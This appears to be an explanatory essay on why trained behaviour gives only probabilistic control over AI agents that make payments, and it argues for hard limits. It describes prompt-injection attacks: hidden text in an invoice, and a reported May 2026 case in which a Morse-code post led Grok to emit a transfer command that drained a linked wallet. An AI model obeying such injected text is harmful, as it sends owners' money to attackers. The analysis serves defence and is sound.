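# Security risks of relying on trained behaviour to control AI agents that move money

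## Agents that can spend, and how training shapes what they do

An autonomous financial agent is a program, driven by a large language model, that holds money or payment credentials and makes transactions without a person approving each one. A language model is software that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. When engineers connect one to a wallet or payment account, the text it produces can trigger a purchase, trade or transfer. As of late 2026, such agents buy data and computing time from other software, shop for consumers and, in pilots, pay corporate bills.

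The owner of an agent wants it to stay within its scope, meaning the actions and resources that the owner has authorised. One way to keep it there is training-based alignment, in which the developer uses examples, human preferences or written principles to adjust the model until unwanted actions become rare. The other is a hard limit, a rule enforced by code or an institution outside the model, which blocks any transaction that breaks it, whatever the model outputs. Training gives only probabilistic control, which makes unwanted actions less likely but doesn't rule them out. How far an owner can safely rely on it when an agent can move money depends on what these agents are and what training does to them.

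### What counts as a financial agent

In *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents in commerce, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for software to count as an agent that can spend. It must keep a persistent state that includes assets or payment instruments, plan and execute transactions independently, need no human approval for each transaction, and interact with outside systems such as blockchains, payment networks, exchanges and other agents. Their term "wallet" can refer to a set of cryptographic keys, a stored-value account or a delegated card credential.

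That leaves out chatbots that give financial advice but cannot act on it, trading tools that wait for a person to confirm, and trading bots that follow fixed rules. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, instead draws the line at the capacity to initiate a transaction under delegated authority. A simple script with a wallet may therefore count, but a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot create obligations does not. Gong's boundary is probably better for a regulator, but it is too wide for a question about training because a script has no training to rely on. An engineer can read its rules and work out what it will do with a given input.

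Conventional quantitative trading falls in between, since many of its models have also learned from data. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes those models as generating price or return predictions, whereas an agent built on a language model repeatedly takes in market information, stores experience, reasons, trades and learns from the outcome. Training therefore shapes a forecast in the older systems and the choice of action in the newer ones.

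Mao and colleagues also distinguish four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, advisory | Analyses data and recommends | Take every action |
| 1, supervised | Proposes transactions and executes pre-approved types within strict limits | Approve exceptions |
| 2, delegated | Executes a broad range of transactions within policy constraints | Review periodically |
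| 3, fully autonomous | Manages a portfolio or a financial operation | Set goals and constraints only |

Their analysis concentrates on Levels 2 and 3. Level 1 is a bit awkward, because an agent that pays routine invoices without sign-off already lacks per-transaction approval for those invoices. The levels also describe the arrangement around a model rather than the model itself, so one company can run a model at Level 0 while another runs the same model, with the same training, at Level 3.

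### From a request to a settled payment

In Gong's example, a firm's agent monitors risk. When a position backed by collateral becomes volatile, the agent needs a fresh price feed from a data seller.

The software around the model assembles one long sequence of text from the developer's and owner's standing instructions, the employee's request, notes from earlier sessions, descriptions of the available tools and whatever those tools have returned so far. The model processes all of it together. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text in that sequence. Prompt injection exploits this weakness.

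The model then produces more text. If this text has an agreed structure, the surrounding software treats it as a tool call, a command that makes another program act. The first call asks the seller for the feed. Suppose the seller uses x402, a payment protocol named after the long-unused web status code 402, "Payment Required". The seller's server returns that code with machine-readable payment instructions, and both are added to the sequence. The model then produces a second tool call, which specifies a payee, an amount and a currency.

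Wallet software then signs the payment with a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers from the account. (For a card payment, a stored credential serves the same purpose.) The signature ties the key to these exact fields but contains no information about why the model produced them. An intermediary called a facilitator verifies the payment and settles it, usually in a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to the dollar. The server releases the data, and the receipt goes back into the text for the agent's next step. On a public blockchain, the transfer can't then be reversed, which makes any earlier mistake more costly.

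Training affects only the part of this path between the input text and the tool call. Gong describes a mismatch between an agent whose reasoning is probabilistic and depends on context, and a settlement system that executes deterministically. Mao and colleagues warn that an agent may reason correctly about a trade and still produce the wrong transaction because of an encoding error or a mistaken unit conversion. For example, if a token is counted in millionths of a dollar, a five-dollar payment needs the number 5,000,000, but an amount with the wrong number of zeros is still a valid instruction.

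In Gong's example, the agent also checks before paying that the seller is on an approved list and that the fee is below its spending cap. The check is a hard limit if the wallet software compares the payee with a stored list, but it relies on trained behaviour if the model reads the list in its instructions and concludes that the seller is on it. After a successful payment, the transaction record could look the same in both cases.

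Restoring human approval for small payments would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) recall in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that web payments of a few cents failed repeatedly because people found it tiring to decide whether each item was worth the money. Agents can make these decisions quickly under a policy that the user sets once, and this market is possible in large part because no person has to approve each payment.

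### How training changes the odds

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. A tool call is a string of tokens, so its probability is a product:

P(tool call | text) = p(t₁ | text) × p(t₂ | text, t₁) × …

The model computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which in exact arithmetic never reaches zero. Every payment that the interface can express therefore has some probability, however small. Training can raise or lower that probability, but only something other than training can remove it.

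In supervised fine-tuning, developers write or collect examples of the responses they want. One example might show an invoice with changed bank details and a response that asks the owner to confirm them. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the demonstrated tokens more likely, which makes the alternatives less likely. When an invoice is unlike any in the examples, the adjusted parameters still determine the response, but no example has shown what it should be.

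Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from comparisons. People choose the better of two responses, a second model learns to predict their choices as a score, and further training pushes the main model towards high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it began. An idealised version of this procedure has an exact solution:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

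Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model pays an unverified supplier in one run out of ten and asks for confirmation in the other nine. Suppose also that asking scores six points higher and β is 1. Training then divides the odds of paying by e⁶, about 400, and the failure rate drops from one in ten to roughly one in 3,600. That is a very good result, but no finite score would bring the rate to zero, and real training only approximates the formula. When the score comes from human feedback, the values it measures are often implicit, which makes them hard to control or even to state, as Allen and colleagues observe.

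Training on written principles is meant to make the intended behaviour explicit. In Constitutional AI, people write a set of principles and an AI system gives feedback based on them. Allen and colleagues name Anthropic as a company that makes a public constitution a key part of its training. A principle such as "do not pay a supplier whose details you have not verified" affects the model through thousands of small parameter changes made during training. No program looks the principle up and enforces it when the model makes a payment.

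A more recent approach trains models to reason in writing about which rule applies and how it bears on the case before they act, and rewards outputs that end in compliance. This probably helps with unfamiliar cases, since the rule can then influence the answer directly. However, the model still generates this reasoning probabilistically, as it does any other text, and can misapply the rule or never mention it. Syed and colleagues list another failure, in which the stated reasoning does not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

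Owners may then train the model again. Xia and colleagues list supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the ways trading agents adapt to markets. If this later training rewards trading performance, it is not guaranteed to preserve the odds set by the developer's safety training.

### Why the outcome stays uncertain

The word "probabilistic" covers two problems here. One is sampling. The software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same request can lead to a payment on Monday and a question to the owner on Tuesday. An engineer can measure how often each outcome occurs by repeating the same input enough times.

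The other problem is generalisation. Nobody knows what the probabilities on a new input will be until someone tries it, because many internal rules fit the same training examples. A model that learned to stop at changed bank details may have learned to compare account numbers with earlier invoices, or it may have learned to react to the urgent tone that the fraudulent letters in its training set shared. Both versions behave identically on every training example, but only the first would stop at a calm, well-written fraud. Syed and colleagues argue more generally that agents meet situations their designers did not anticipate, so their safety properties have to hold beyond the training data. Developers cannot check whether those properties hold by repeating old inputs.

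In November 2026 the card network Visa published results for 22 models from 12 laboratories on 15 shopping tasks, with three attempts at each. A model had to draw out the customer's needs in conversation and decline to buy if nothing fitted. Models passed in 57.2% of runs, but all three attempts succeeded only 34.2% of the time. That figure would have been about 19% if every run had been independent with the same odds, and 57.2% if chance had played no part. The actual result lies in between, so there were stable differences between models and tasks, but also a good deal of variation from one run to the next. Some of that variation may come from the conversation rather than from the sampling of any single reply. Of the failed runs, 54% still ended in a purchase, or about 23% of all runs. Visa sells services for agent payments. Its test measures skill at shopping and does not yet cover checkout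 or payment, so it is decent evidence about consistency but weak evidence about obedience to limits.

Engineers can switch off sampling so that the model always picks the most likely token, a setting called temperature zero. This makes its behaviour repeatable, but whether that behaviour is correct depends on which token training made most likely. Suppose that, for a particular invoice, a model gives 55% to the wrong payee and 45% to the right one at the token where the two account numbers diverge. It pays the wrong party in a little over half of runs with sampling, and in every run without it. If the percentages were reversed, switching off sampling would eliminate the error on that invoice. But a different date or a reworded line makes a new input, for which the other payee may be more likely.

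Perfect repeatability is also hard to achieve, because parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order and so round them differently. Gong describes EigenAI, a proposal for deterministic inference that lets outsiders re-run a model and challenge its output. If it works, it would prove only that a given model produced a given output from a given input. Allen and colleagues describe the same limit for trusted computing in general. A certificate can show that a program ran as claimed on its input, and a verified data feed can show where the data came from, but neither can show that the data are true.

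Many operators add classifiers, separate models that screen what goes into the agent or what comes out of it. A classifier learns from labelled examples, gives each case a score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more bad payments but also more good ones. Visa (2026) presented its Large Transaction Model, which learned from billions of transactions, as a way to detect more fraud while declining fewer legitimate purchases. Classifiers are worth having. If a model errs once in a thousand cases and a classifier misses one error in a hundred, the pair lets through one error in 100,000 cases, provided the two fail independently. They may not, since an input strange enough to mislead the model may be strange to the classifier too. Even outside the model, a classifier is not a hard limit on bad payments, because it also learned what counts as bad from training.

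### Where agents spend money in late 2026

Card networks have built extensive infrastructure for agents but so far carry little agent traffic. In December 2025 Visa counted "hundreds" of agent-initiated transactions in controlled pilots, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. Ten months later it had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). Visa (2026) counts more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets in its Agentic Ready programme, and in November it opened the programme to more than 140 participants on the merchant side so they could test agent-initiated transactions. Apart from the December 2025 figure, these are counts of participants, not payments. On Mastercard's third-quarter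 earnings call, its chief executive said the market was in its "early days", with volumes rising every week but not yet significant overall, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

The evidence on banks is older and thinner. Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 75% of financial firms already used AI. About 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous. AI use changes quickly, so a two-year-old survey is best read as a starting point. Gong expects banks to let agents prepare instructions and gather evidence well before they let an outside agent sign anything.

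Crypto payments are more visible, because public blockchains record each one. Mao and colleagues found that the protocols varied widely in maturity in early 2026. Several were drafts or research proposals, x402 had early adopters, and the most mature was the Machine Payments Protocol from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo. Some open-source agents give the model more control than any card scheme does. With OpenClaw, a framework for building agents, the model can control private keys directly or hold delegated authority to sign transactions.

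Estimates of x402's size differ. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted volume of about $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions since May 2025. *Who's actually paying*, by the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs, finds roughly $52.7 million over 198.9 million settlements on three blockchains. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, another blockchain-analysis company, counted about 138.5 million transactions on a single blockchain, Base, by the end of September 2026. The counts cover different chains and adjust differently for activity that isn't real commerce. None of them shows that a language model chose each payment, since a plain script can also use the protocol.

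The payments are tiny, averaging about 14 cents by Visa's figures and about 26 cents by TRM Labs'. More than 87% of those in the Chainalysis study were worth ten cents or less, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. In the same study, the median time between a wallet's first funding and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that people now set up wallets specifically for software to spend from.

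## How a small failure rate becomes a large loss

If one in 100,000 of the 109.6 million x402 payments in Visa's count had gone to the wrong payee, there would have been about 1,100 mistakes. At an average of 14 cents each, they would have cost around $150 in total, too little to justify redesigning a payment system. A company whose agent makes mistakes at the same rate but can spend from the main treasury account could lose far more, because a single mistaken payment could be much larger.

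### The arithmetic of repetition

Let p be the chance that a single transaction fails, meaning that the agent does something its owner has not authorised. The chance that it goes right is 1 − p. If the transactions are independent, the chance that all n of them go right is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, so

P(at least one failure in n transactions) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p this is very close to 1 − e^(−np), where np is the expected number of failures. With p at 1 in 100,000 and 10,000 transactions a day, the figures are:

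| Period | Transactions | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 week | 70,000 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 30 days | 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 year | 3,650,000 | 36.5 | Practically certain |

At this error rate, the agent makes a mistake every ten days on average, while a clerk making ten payments per working day would make one about every forty years. To reduce the chance of a failure within 30 days to 1%, p would have to be about one in 30 million, which is 300 times lower.

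An agent's p also depends on what it is asked to do. In the earlier supplier example, training cut the failure rate on invoices from unverified suppliers to one in 3,600. If one invoice in thirty comes from an unverified supplier, and the agent never fails on the rest, p over all invoices is about 1 in 100,000. If the company then takes on many new suppliers and the unverified share doubles, p doubles too, even though the model hasn't changed.

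The formula treats the failure rate p as known, which is optimistic for rates this low. It also assumes that failures are independent, but agents built on the same model may fail together.

### How often and how much

If each failure costs $50, three failures a month cost $150. Now suppose that one failure in a hundred moves a $5 million balance instead. The expected monthly loss from those large failures is

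3 × 1/100 × $5,000,000 = $150,000

The failure rate has not changed, but the expected loss is a thousand times larger. Almost all of it comes from a tail loss, a rare loss large enough to outweigh many ordinary ones. A single large failure costs as much as 100,000 ordinary $50 failures, which would take more than 2,700 years to accumulate at three a month.

The owner probably won't have any warning before a large loss. The chance of one is about 3% in any given month, so about 97% of months look like the harmless version. After a year, there is still a 70% chance that the large loss hasn't happened and that the accounts show only mistakes costing $150 a month. An expected loss of $150,000 is also a poor guide for a company that a $5 million loss would bankrupt, because the company wouldn't survive to average that loss over later good months.

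The amounts involved in ordinary payment fraud are also uneven, so ranking types of fraud by number of cases can put the less costly type first. In Belgium in 2025, cards accounted for about 77% of reported fraud cases, but credit transfers, with about 22% of cases, made up more than 83% of the money, according to WAM's *Value of fraudulent transactions rises by 35% to €369 million in 2025* (2026). The average fraudulent transfer was €2,392, compared with €129 for a card payment.

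Frequency and size also have different remedies. Making the model ten times more reliable would reduce the expected loss in the example from $150,000 to $15,000. A rule in the wallet software that blocks any payment above $500 would reduce it to roughly $165, provided the agent does not then send the balance out in $500 payments. Training alone would have to make the model about 900 times more reliable to achieve the same reduction.

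### What makes a single failure so large

A wrong trading signal, as Gong points out, does not immediately move any assets, whereas a payment instruction or a wallet signature changes who owns what. How much a bad instruction costs depends on the money within the agent's reach and on whether anyone can get it back:

expected loss = transactions × p × average amount moved × share never recovered

Training mostly affects p. The last two terms depend on how the owner set up the account and on the payment system behind it.

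The loss from an agent's mistake depends partly on how much money the agent can access. Suppose an agent converts a $5 stablecoin payment into millionths of a dollar twice, turning it into an instruction to pay $5 million. The transfer fails from a wallet that holds $1,500 but goes through from a treasury wallet that holds enough to cover it. An ordinary private key gives whoever holds it control of the whole account. Gong therefore considers it unacceptable to let an agent use an unconstrained key or corporate card.

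The share of lost money that is never recovered depends on settlement finality, the point after which a payment or trade cannot be reversed. Under the main European direct-debit scheme, payers can demand their money back within eight weeks without giving a reason (EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025)). Instant bank transfers finish within seconds and leave little opportunity for recovery, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026), which draws on central bank data. In Cyprus, their fraud rate by value was on average twice that of conventional transfers. Fraudsters may prefer instant transfers because the money is hard to recall, though differences in who uses them could also explain the gap. On a public blockchain, usually no institution can undo a transfer. Mondaq's *Reviewing EU Payments, Crypto-Assets And AI-linked Fraud Trends*, a law-firm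 summary of recent European supervisory publications, lists the speed and irreversibility of crypto transactions among the factors that magnify harm to consumers.

Losses from a given failure rate are larger when payments are final. If the owner could recover 90% of misdirected money, the $150,000 loss in the example would fall to $15,000, as it would if the model made a tenth as many errors. Finality also makes monitoring less useful. A bookkeeper who checks the accounts every evening can find a bad card payment in time to dispute it, but after final settlement the same check can only prevent the next bad payment. At 10,000 transactions a day, more than 400 leave the account every hour, so an agent that repeats a mistake may send many bad payments before anyone stops it, even if the first is discovered quickly.

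### Limits on the average and limits on every day

One might hope to build the cost of violations into the training itself. Constrained reinforcement learning does this by training a model to earn as much as it can while the average cost of its violations stays within a budget d:

maximise E[return] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

A common way to solve the problem is to turn the limit into a penalty λ and maximise E[return] − λ × E[cost], where E means the expected value. If λ is $10,000 per violation, a violation expected to earn $15,000 raises the model's score by $5,000, and training pushes the model towards it. The training is working as designed when this happens, because a limit on the average permits violations as long as they are rare enough or profitable enough.

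An average-cost limit is the wrong kind of limit for some rules, such as those in an investment mandate. A mandate is an agreement between a client and a portfolio manager about what the portfolio may hold, for example at most 30% in shares during a crisis. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, 2026) describes an average-cost limit as creating an "exchange rate" at which high returns can make up for violations. A real mandate has no such rate, because each day the portfolio either satisfies the rules or doesn't, and high returns over a quarter don't cancel a breach.

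Yıldız and colleagues trained small neural networks, not language models, to divide a portfolio among ten funds holding shares, bonds and commodities. The networks had to follow six rules, with thresholds that depended on whether a statistical model classified the market as rising, falling or in crisis. The rules required at least 40% in shares in a rising market and allowed at most 30% in a crisis, so no fixed portfolio could comply throughout. The networks learned from data for 2005 to 2020 and then ran from January 2021 to May 2026 with nothing correcting their decisions.

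| Approach | Days in breach | Crisis days in breach | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on returns only | 96–98% | 98–100% | 92–116% |
| Violations penalised in the reward | 33.4% | 56.5% | 58.7% |
| Trained directly on the rules | 4.8% | 25.2% | 39.8% |
| Simple program that applies the rules | 0% | 0% | 58.1% |

The third approach keeps compliance out of the reward and instead adds a separate term to the training objective, which estimates the probability that the network's own allocation satisfies every rule. Networks trained this way broke the rules much less often than those trained with the penalty. Their breaches were also shallower, with a median of 4.6 percentage points beyond the limit, against roughly 20 for networks trained on returns alone. But they still broke the rules on 4.8% of days, or about twelve trading days a year, and putting more weight on the rules stopped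 helping once breaches had fallen to around 5%. Breaches were most common in crises, when the mandate probably matters most to the client, although the test period contained only 97 crisis days and the results varied a lot between training runs.

The comparison is less clean than it looks in the table. The paper reports the penalty method at only one weight, and a heavier penalty might have done better. It also did not test a true budgeted constraint. In theory, setting the budget d to zero would close the loophole, since a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is (almost) always zero. Training would still have to reach that solution, and the plateau near 5% suggests this may be hard. The simple program's record is perfect by construction, because the program and the audit used the same market label. Its higher return may reflect those five years more than the method.

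Yıldız and colleagues propose using training alongside a check that runs before each trade. They call this check "non-negotiable" in production and see the value of their method in giving it less to correct. Their figures cover only networks that always take their single preferred action. Breaches became more frequent when the networks sampled actions at random.

### Can training instil an absolute prohibition?

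Developers could try to train an agent to refuse certain actions, however large the apparent benefit. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues for this on the grounds that if a system sets out to do something its makers are almost certain they would never want, it is far more likely to have gone wrong than to have found a good reason. Barrington's example is mass killing, but the argument also applies quite well to an agent whose reasoning leads it to send the entire treasury to an unknown address.

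In Barrington's model, the agent ranks actions by how well they respect its duties and uses the value they produce only to break ties, so no amount of profit can justify a violation. But this rule runs into trouble with risk. If the agent must avoid any chance of a violation, it can do nothing, since every payment carries some chance of being wrong. If it must avoid only actions that are certain to violate a duty, it can take enormous gambles. Barrington's solution is to have the agent calculate the expected violation, round it to the nearest multiple of some number, and permit the action if the result is zero.

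Rounding small risks down to zero fails when an agent makes many payments. In the $5 million example, the chance of a catastrophic failure is one in ten million per transaction, which is an expected loss of 50 cents. An agent that rounds to the nearest $10 ignores that loss, but over 300,000 transactions a month the expected losses add up to $150,000. In a footnote, Barrington discusses a similar case, where an agent splits one forbidden act into many acts that each carry a small risk, and suggests that the rounding should become finer as the agent accumulates risk. That seems right to me in principle, but somebody has to keep a running total across sessions and across every copy of the agent, and a language model has no record of that total unless the surrounding software provides one.

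Barrington outlines two ways to train such an agent. One is to punish it for taking too great a risk even when the gamble succeeds, so that it learns to avoid the risk and not just the bad outcome. The other is to train one module that proposes actions and another, the vetoer, that blocks unacceptable ones. *Absolutist AI* argues for these designs without testing them, and it concedes that developers would still have to specify the duties precisely and train them in adequately. Training might produce an agent that ranks a prohibition above any profit and so has no incentive to trade one for the other, but that agent could still misread an account number. The vetoer is also a learned system with its own error rate. If engineers replace it with fixed code, the prohibition becomes a hard limit, at least for rules that code can express.

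### Why card payments can tolerate fraud

A payment system can be acceptable with a failure rate above zero, as card payments show. In 2024, about 17.06 million of the 111.05 billion payments made with cards from the European Economic Area were fraudulent, according to the EBA and ECB. Fraud accounted for 0.015% of these payments by number and 0.033% by value. Cyprus Mail's *Fraudsters target high-value credit transfers in Cyprus as losses double* (2026) gives a euro area figure of 0.016% by number for the first half of 2025 and reports that the Central Bank of Cyprus considers the country's fraud levels "acceptable".

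So card payments go wrong about fifteen times as often as those of the agent in the worked example. Remote card payments are a fairer comparison because agents pay remotely, and their rate was 0.068% by number, nearly seventy times the agent's. Banks could probably lower these rates by requiring strong authentication, such as a password plus a phone, for every purchase. They applied it to only 40% of electronic card payments in 2024, partly because the rules exempt many small contactless ones. Regulators and banks have accepted some fraud in exchange for convenience, which seems reasonable.

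This is a strong argument for probabilistic control, but it depends on the average card fraud being small. In 2024 it was €76. At the card fraud rate, 300,000 payments a month would include about 45 frauds, worth about €3,400 in total. Credit transfers had a much lower fraud rate, about 0.002% by number, but the average fraud was €2,155. At that rate, 300,000 transfers would include about six frauds, worth nearly €13,000 in total. The EBA and ECB note that spending limits, which are often lower for cards, can affect how much money each transaction exposes. Part of the card system's tolerance for failure therefore depends on hard limits.

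Card losses are also often reversible. A cardholder can dispute a payment, and the bank then reclaims the money from the merchant through a chargeback (24.hu, *Hétszeresére nőtt a bankkártyás csalások száma Magyarországon négy év alatt*, 2026). Under the zero-liability principle, customers do not pay for unauthorised transactions if they were not grossly negligent and reported the problem in time. Banks and merchants then spread the losses over an enormous number of payments. However, users still bore 38% of card-fraud losses across the European Economic Area in 2024, and the EBA and ECB name Hungary, the country 24.hu writes about, among those where users bore the overwhelming majority.

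An agent's mistakes may not qualify for this protection. In most card fraud, a thief issues the payment order, whereas a deceived agent sends the money itself, with valid credentials. That looks more like a credit-transfer scam, in which the fraudster persuades the account holder to pay. Users bore around 85% of credit-transfer fraud losses in 2024. According to the consumer organisation Which?, Britain now requires banks to refund most victims of such scams, but only up to £85,000 and not for payments to overseas accounts. Even if the scheme covered a company that lost $5 million, most of the loss would be above that limit.

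### When lower odds are good enough

An owner can reasonably accept a probabilistic standard when they can afford to lose both the worst single payment and the worst run of payments that could leave before someone stops the agent. They should also be able to afford the expected total loss under a pessimistic estimate of p, since the true value is uncertain and an attacker may be looking for inputs on which the agent fails. Reversible payments and pooled losses make the standard easier to meet. If payments are final on arrival and the owner bears the whole loss, the amount the agent can move has to be correspondingly smaller.

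An agent might make 10,000 data purchases a day at 14 cents each, from a wallet that its owner tops up to $1,500 every morning. Even if it fails once in 1,000 purchases, a hundred times as often as in the worked example, ordinary mistakes cost about $42 a month. If everything goes wrong at once, the owner loses $1,500 that day. Better training would help but is hardly urgent. For an agent with access to a $5 million treasury, even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is too high, unless its owner can absorb the loss or restrict what the agent can reach.

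Some rules do not fit this test because any breach is unacceptable, whatever it costs. If a portfolio manager has promised a client to stay within a mandate every day, a low average breach rate does not keep that promise. The manager needs a check that can block a trade before it is made if it would break the mandate.

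## Hostile instructions and false data in what the agent reads

The failure rate p in the earlier arithmetic is an average over ordinary transactions, so it does not measure how often an agent fails under attack. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent can look for an input that makes it fail and then send that input. A model that pays the wrong party once in 100,000 ordinary invoices might do so nine times in ten on an invoice that an attacker wrote to cause that error.

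In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that the agent treats as an instruction and follows. An attacker can also supply false information, such as an invented news story or a wrong price, so that the agent produces a bad result by following its owner's genuine instructions. Training seems more likely to help against injection, because the model can learn to refuse the attacker's instruction.

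### How injected text becomes a payment

Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers. An attacker sends it a PDF invoice containing a passage meant for the software that processes invoices, perhaps in white type on a white background. In the passage, the attacker claims that the supplier has changed banks and that the new account needs no confirmation. The program that extracts text from the PDF copies this passage into the same sequence of text that holds the owner's instructions. Web pages, product reviews, social media posts and messages from other agents can contain similar passages.

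A hidden passage in an invoice can raise the odds of a bad payment. Suppose an invoice has changed bank details but no hidden passage, and the odds that the model pays it instead of asking the owner are 1 to 10,000. If adding a hidden passage multiplies those odds by 1,000, they become 1 to 10, and the model pays in about 9% of runs. If a different wording multiplies the original odds by 100,000, they become 10 to 1, and the model pays in about 91% of runs. Developers can train the model to start from lower odds or to react less to such passages, but the attacker can keep trying new wordings.

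The resulting tool call is valid, so the wallet software signs it, and the transaction record looks like any other supplier payment. An investigator would have to read the PDF to find out what happened.

### Why ranking instructions does not create a boundary

Developers train models to prioritise text according to its source, and the surrounding software marks whether each part comes from the developer, the owner or an outside tool. The training examples include documents with hidden commands, and the model scores well if it ignores them and continues the owner's task.

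This lowers the success rate, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else. An operating system can stop a program from writing to a file, whatever the program contains, but a language model has no component that stops low-ranked text from influencing the choice of payee. Training only reduces how much influence such text usually has.

The agent also needs low-ranked text to do its job. An owner who tells the agent to pay incoming invoices wants it to send the amount on each invoice to the account listed there. The model has to pay honest invoices and refuse dishonest ones, but the invoice itself may not contain the facts that distinguish them.

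Ranking also has to generalise. A model that has learned to ignore hidden commands in plain English might still obey one written in a cipher. Engineers can instead keep untrusted text away from the component that chooses actions, but that limit comes from the system's design rather than from training.

### What a theorem says about rare behaviour

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can bring out a behaviour no matter how rare training has made it.

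They give every sentence a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model has read anything. The theorem assumes that α is greater than zero and that P₋ behaves badly whatever text precedes it, so that its expected score never exceeds some negative number γ. The two components must also stay distinguishable. After P₋ has generated a text of any length, the log-probability of its next sentence must on average be higher under P₋ than under P₊ by more than β.

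Given these assumptions, for any small number ε there is a prompt that pushes the whole model's expected score below γ + ε. The length of this prompt, in sentences, is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof works by changing the odds between the components. After the model has read a text s, the odds that it is continuing in the manner of P₋ are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Each further sentence typical of P₋ multiplies these odds by about e^β. The odds therefore grow exponentially with the length of the text, so a fairly short prompt can make up for a very small α.

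Wolf and colleagues estimate that, for behaviours such as agreeableness in Llama models, log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the theorem guarantees an attack prompt of five sentences when α is about one in 66 million, and one of seven sentences when α is about one in ten trillion. Making the behaviour roughly 160,000 times rarer therefore lengthens the guaranteed attack by only two sentences.

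In a test, Llama 2 13B chat, a model trained with human feedback, moved towards the unwanted behaviour after about three sentences. Protective text at the start of the prompt helps somewhat. Under stronger assumptions, the length of an attack guaranteed to work grows in proportion to the length of that text. If the developer samples n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the attack only has to be (log n)/β longer.

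The theorem does not show how easy an attack is in practice. Its proof builds the prompt by sampling from P₋, a component that nobody can extract from a real model. In the experiment, Wolf and colleagues substituted a model they had fine-tuned to behave badly. An attacker facing a closed commercial model would have to find a substitute or search by trial and error. However, the formula gives only a sufficient prompt length, so shorter attacks may exist.

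The theorem also assumes more than that every payment has some probability above zero. A wrong payment could be a random slip that no particular kind of text makes more likely, in which case there is no persistent component for a prompt to strengthen. Whether a given model contains a component that pays strangers regardless of what it has read is an empirical question. The main theorem also assumes that the attacker writes the entire prompt, whereas a hostile invoice is usually a small part of a long sequence. The theorem covers only what a model writes, so it doesn't apply to a wallet that refuses the payment.

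The result is still useful because it shows that, in the model Wolf and colleagues analyse, an agent that almost never misbehaves on ordinary inputs won't necessarily behave as well under attack. They also conjecture that training with human feedback can make a bad behaviour both rarer and easier to single out, since their estimate of β was about five times larger for the trained model than for the same model without that training.

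### The two Bankr thefts of May 2026

Bankr is a crypto service where users ask an AI agent in plain language to carry out transactions, such as swapping or transferring a token. Bankr lost money in two separate incidents in May 2026, which press accounts often confuse.

The earlier theft was from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. According to the Russian outlet The Insider, which relays CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it, and its public reply contained a transfer command addressed to Bankr's bot. The bot carried out the command and sent three billion DRB tokens to the attacker.

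The OECD's entry *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (4 May 2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives about $174,000, although the figure in its headline is $150,000.

The wallet also held a membership token that gave it wider transfer rights within Bankr. The Insider reports that the attacker found the token already there, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* reports that the attacker sent it, which would mean the attacker was able to expand the wallet's permissions.

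The Insider reports that Bankr had earlier blocked its bot from acting on Grok's replies to prevent prompt injection, but had not included the block in the newest version of the agent. This simple rule in code would probably have stopped the theft. Bankr added such a block again afterwards.

Better training of Grok might not have solved the problem, because decoding Morse code for a stranger is a normal task for a chatbot. A check on the sender's identity would have passed, since the transfer command did come from the account that controlled the wallet. The weak point was that Bankr's system accepted a model's public posts as authorisation to spend, even though anyone on X could influence those posts.

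A Bankr developer said that 80% of the money had come back. TodayOnChain reports that a group called the DRB Task Force disputed this account, claiming that the attacker offered to return funds only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details. Either way, the recovery depended on the attacker's cooperation.

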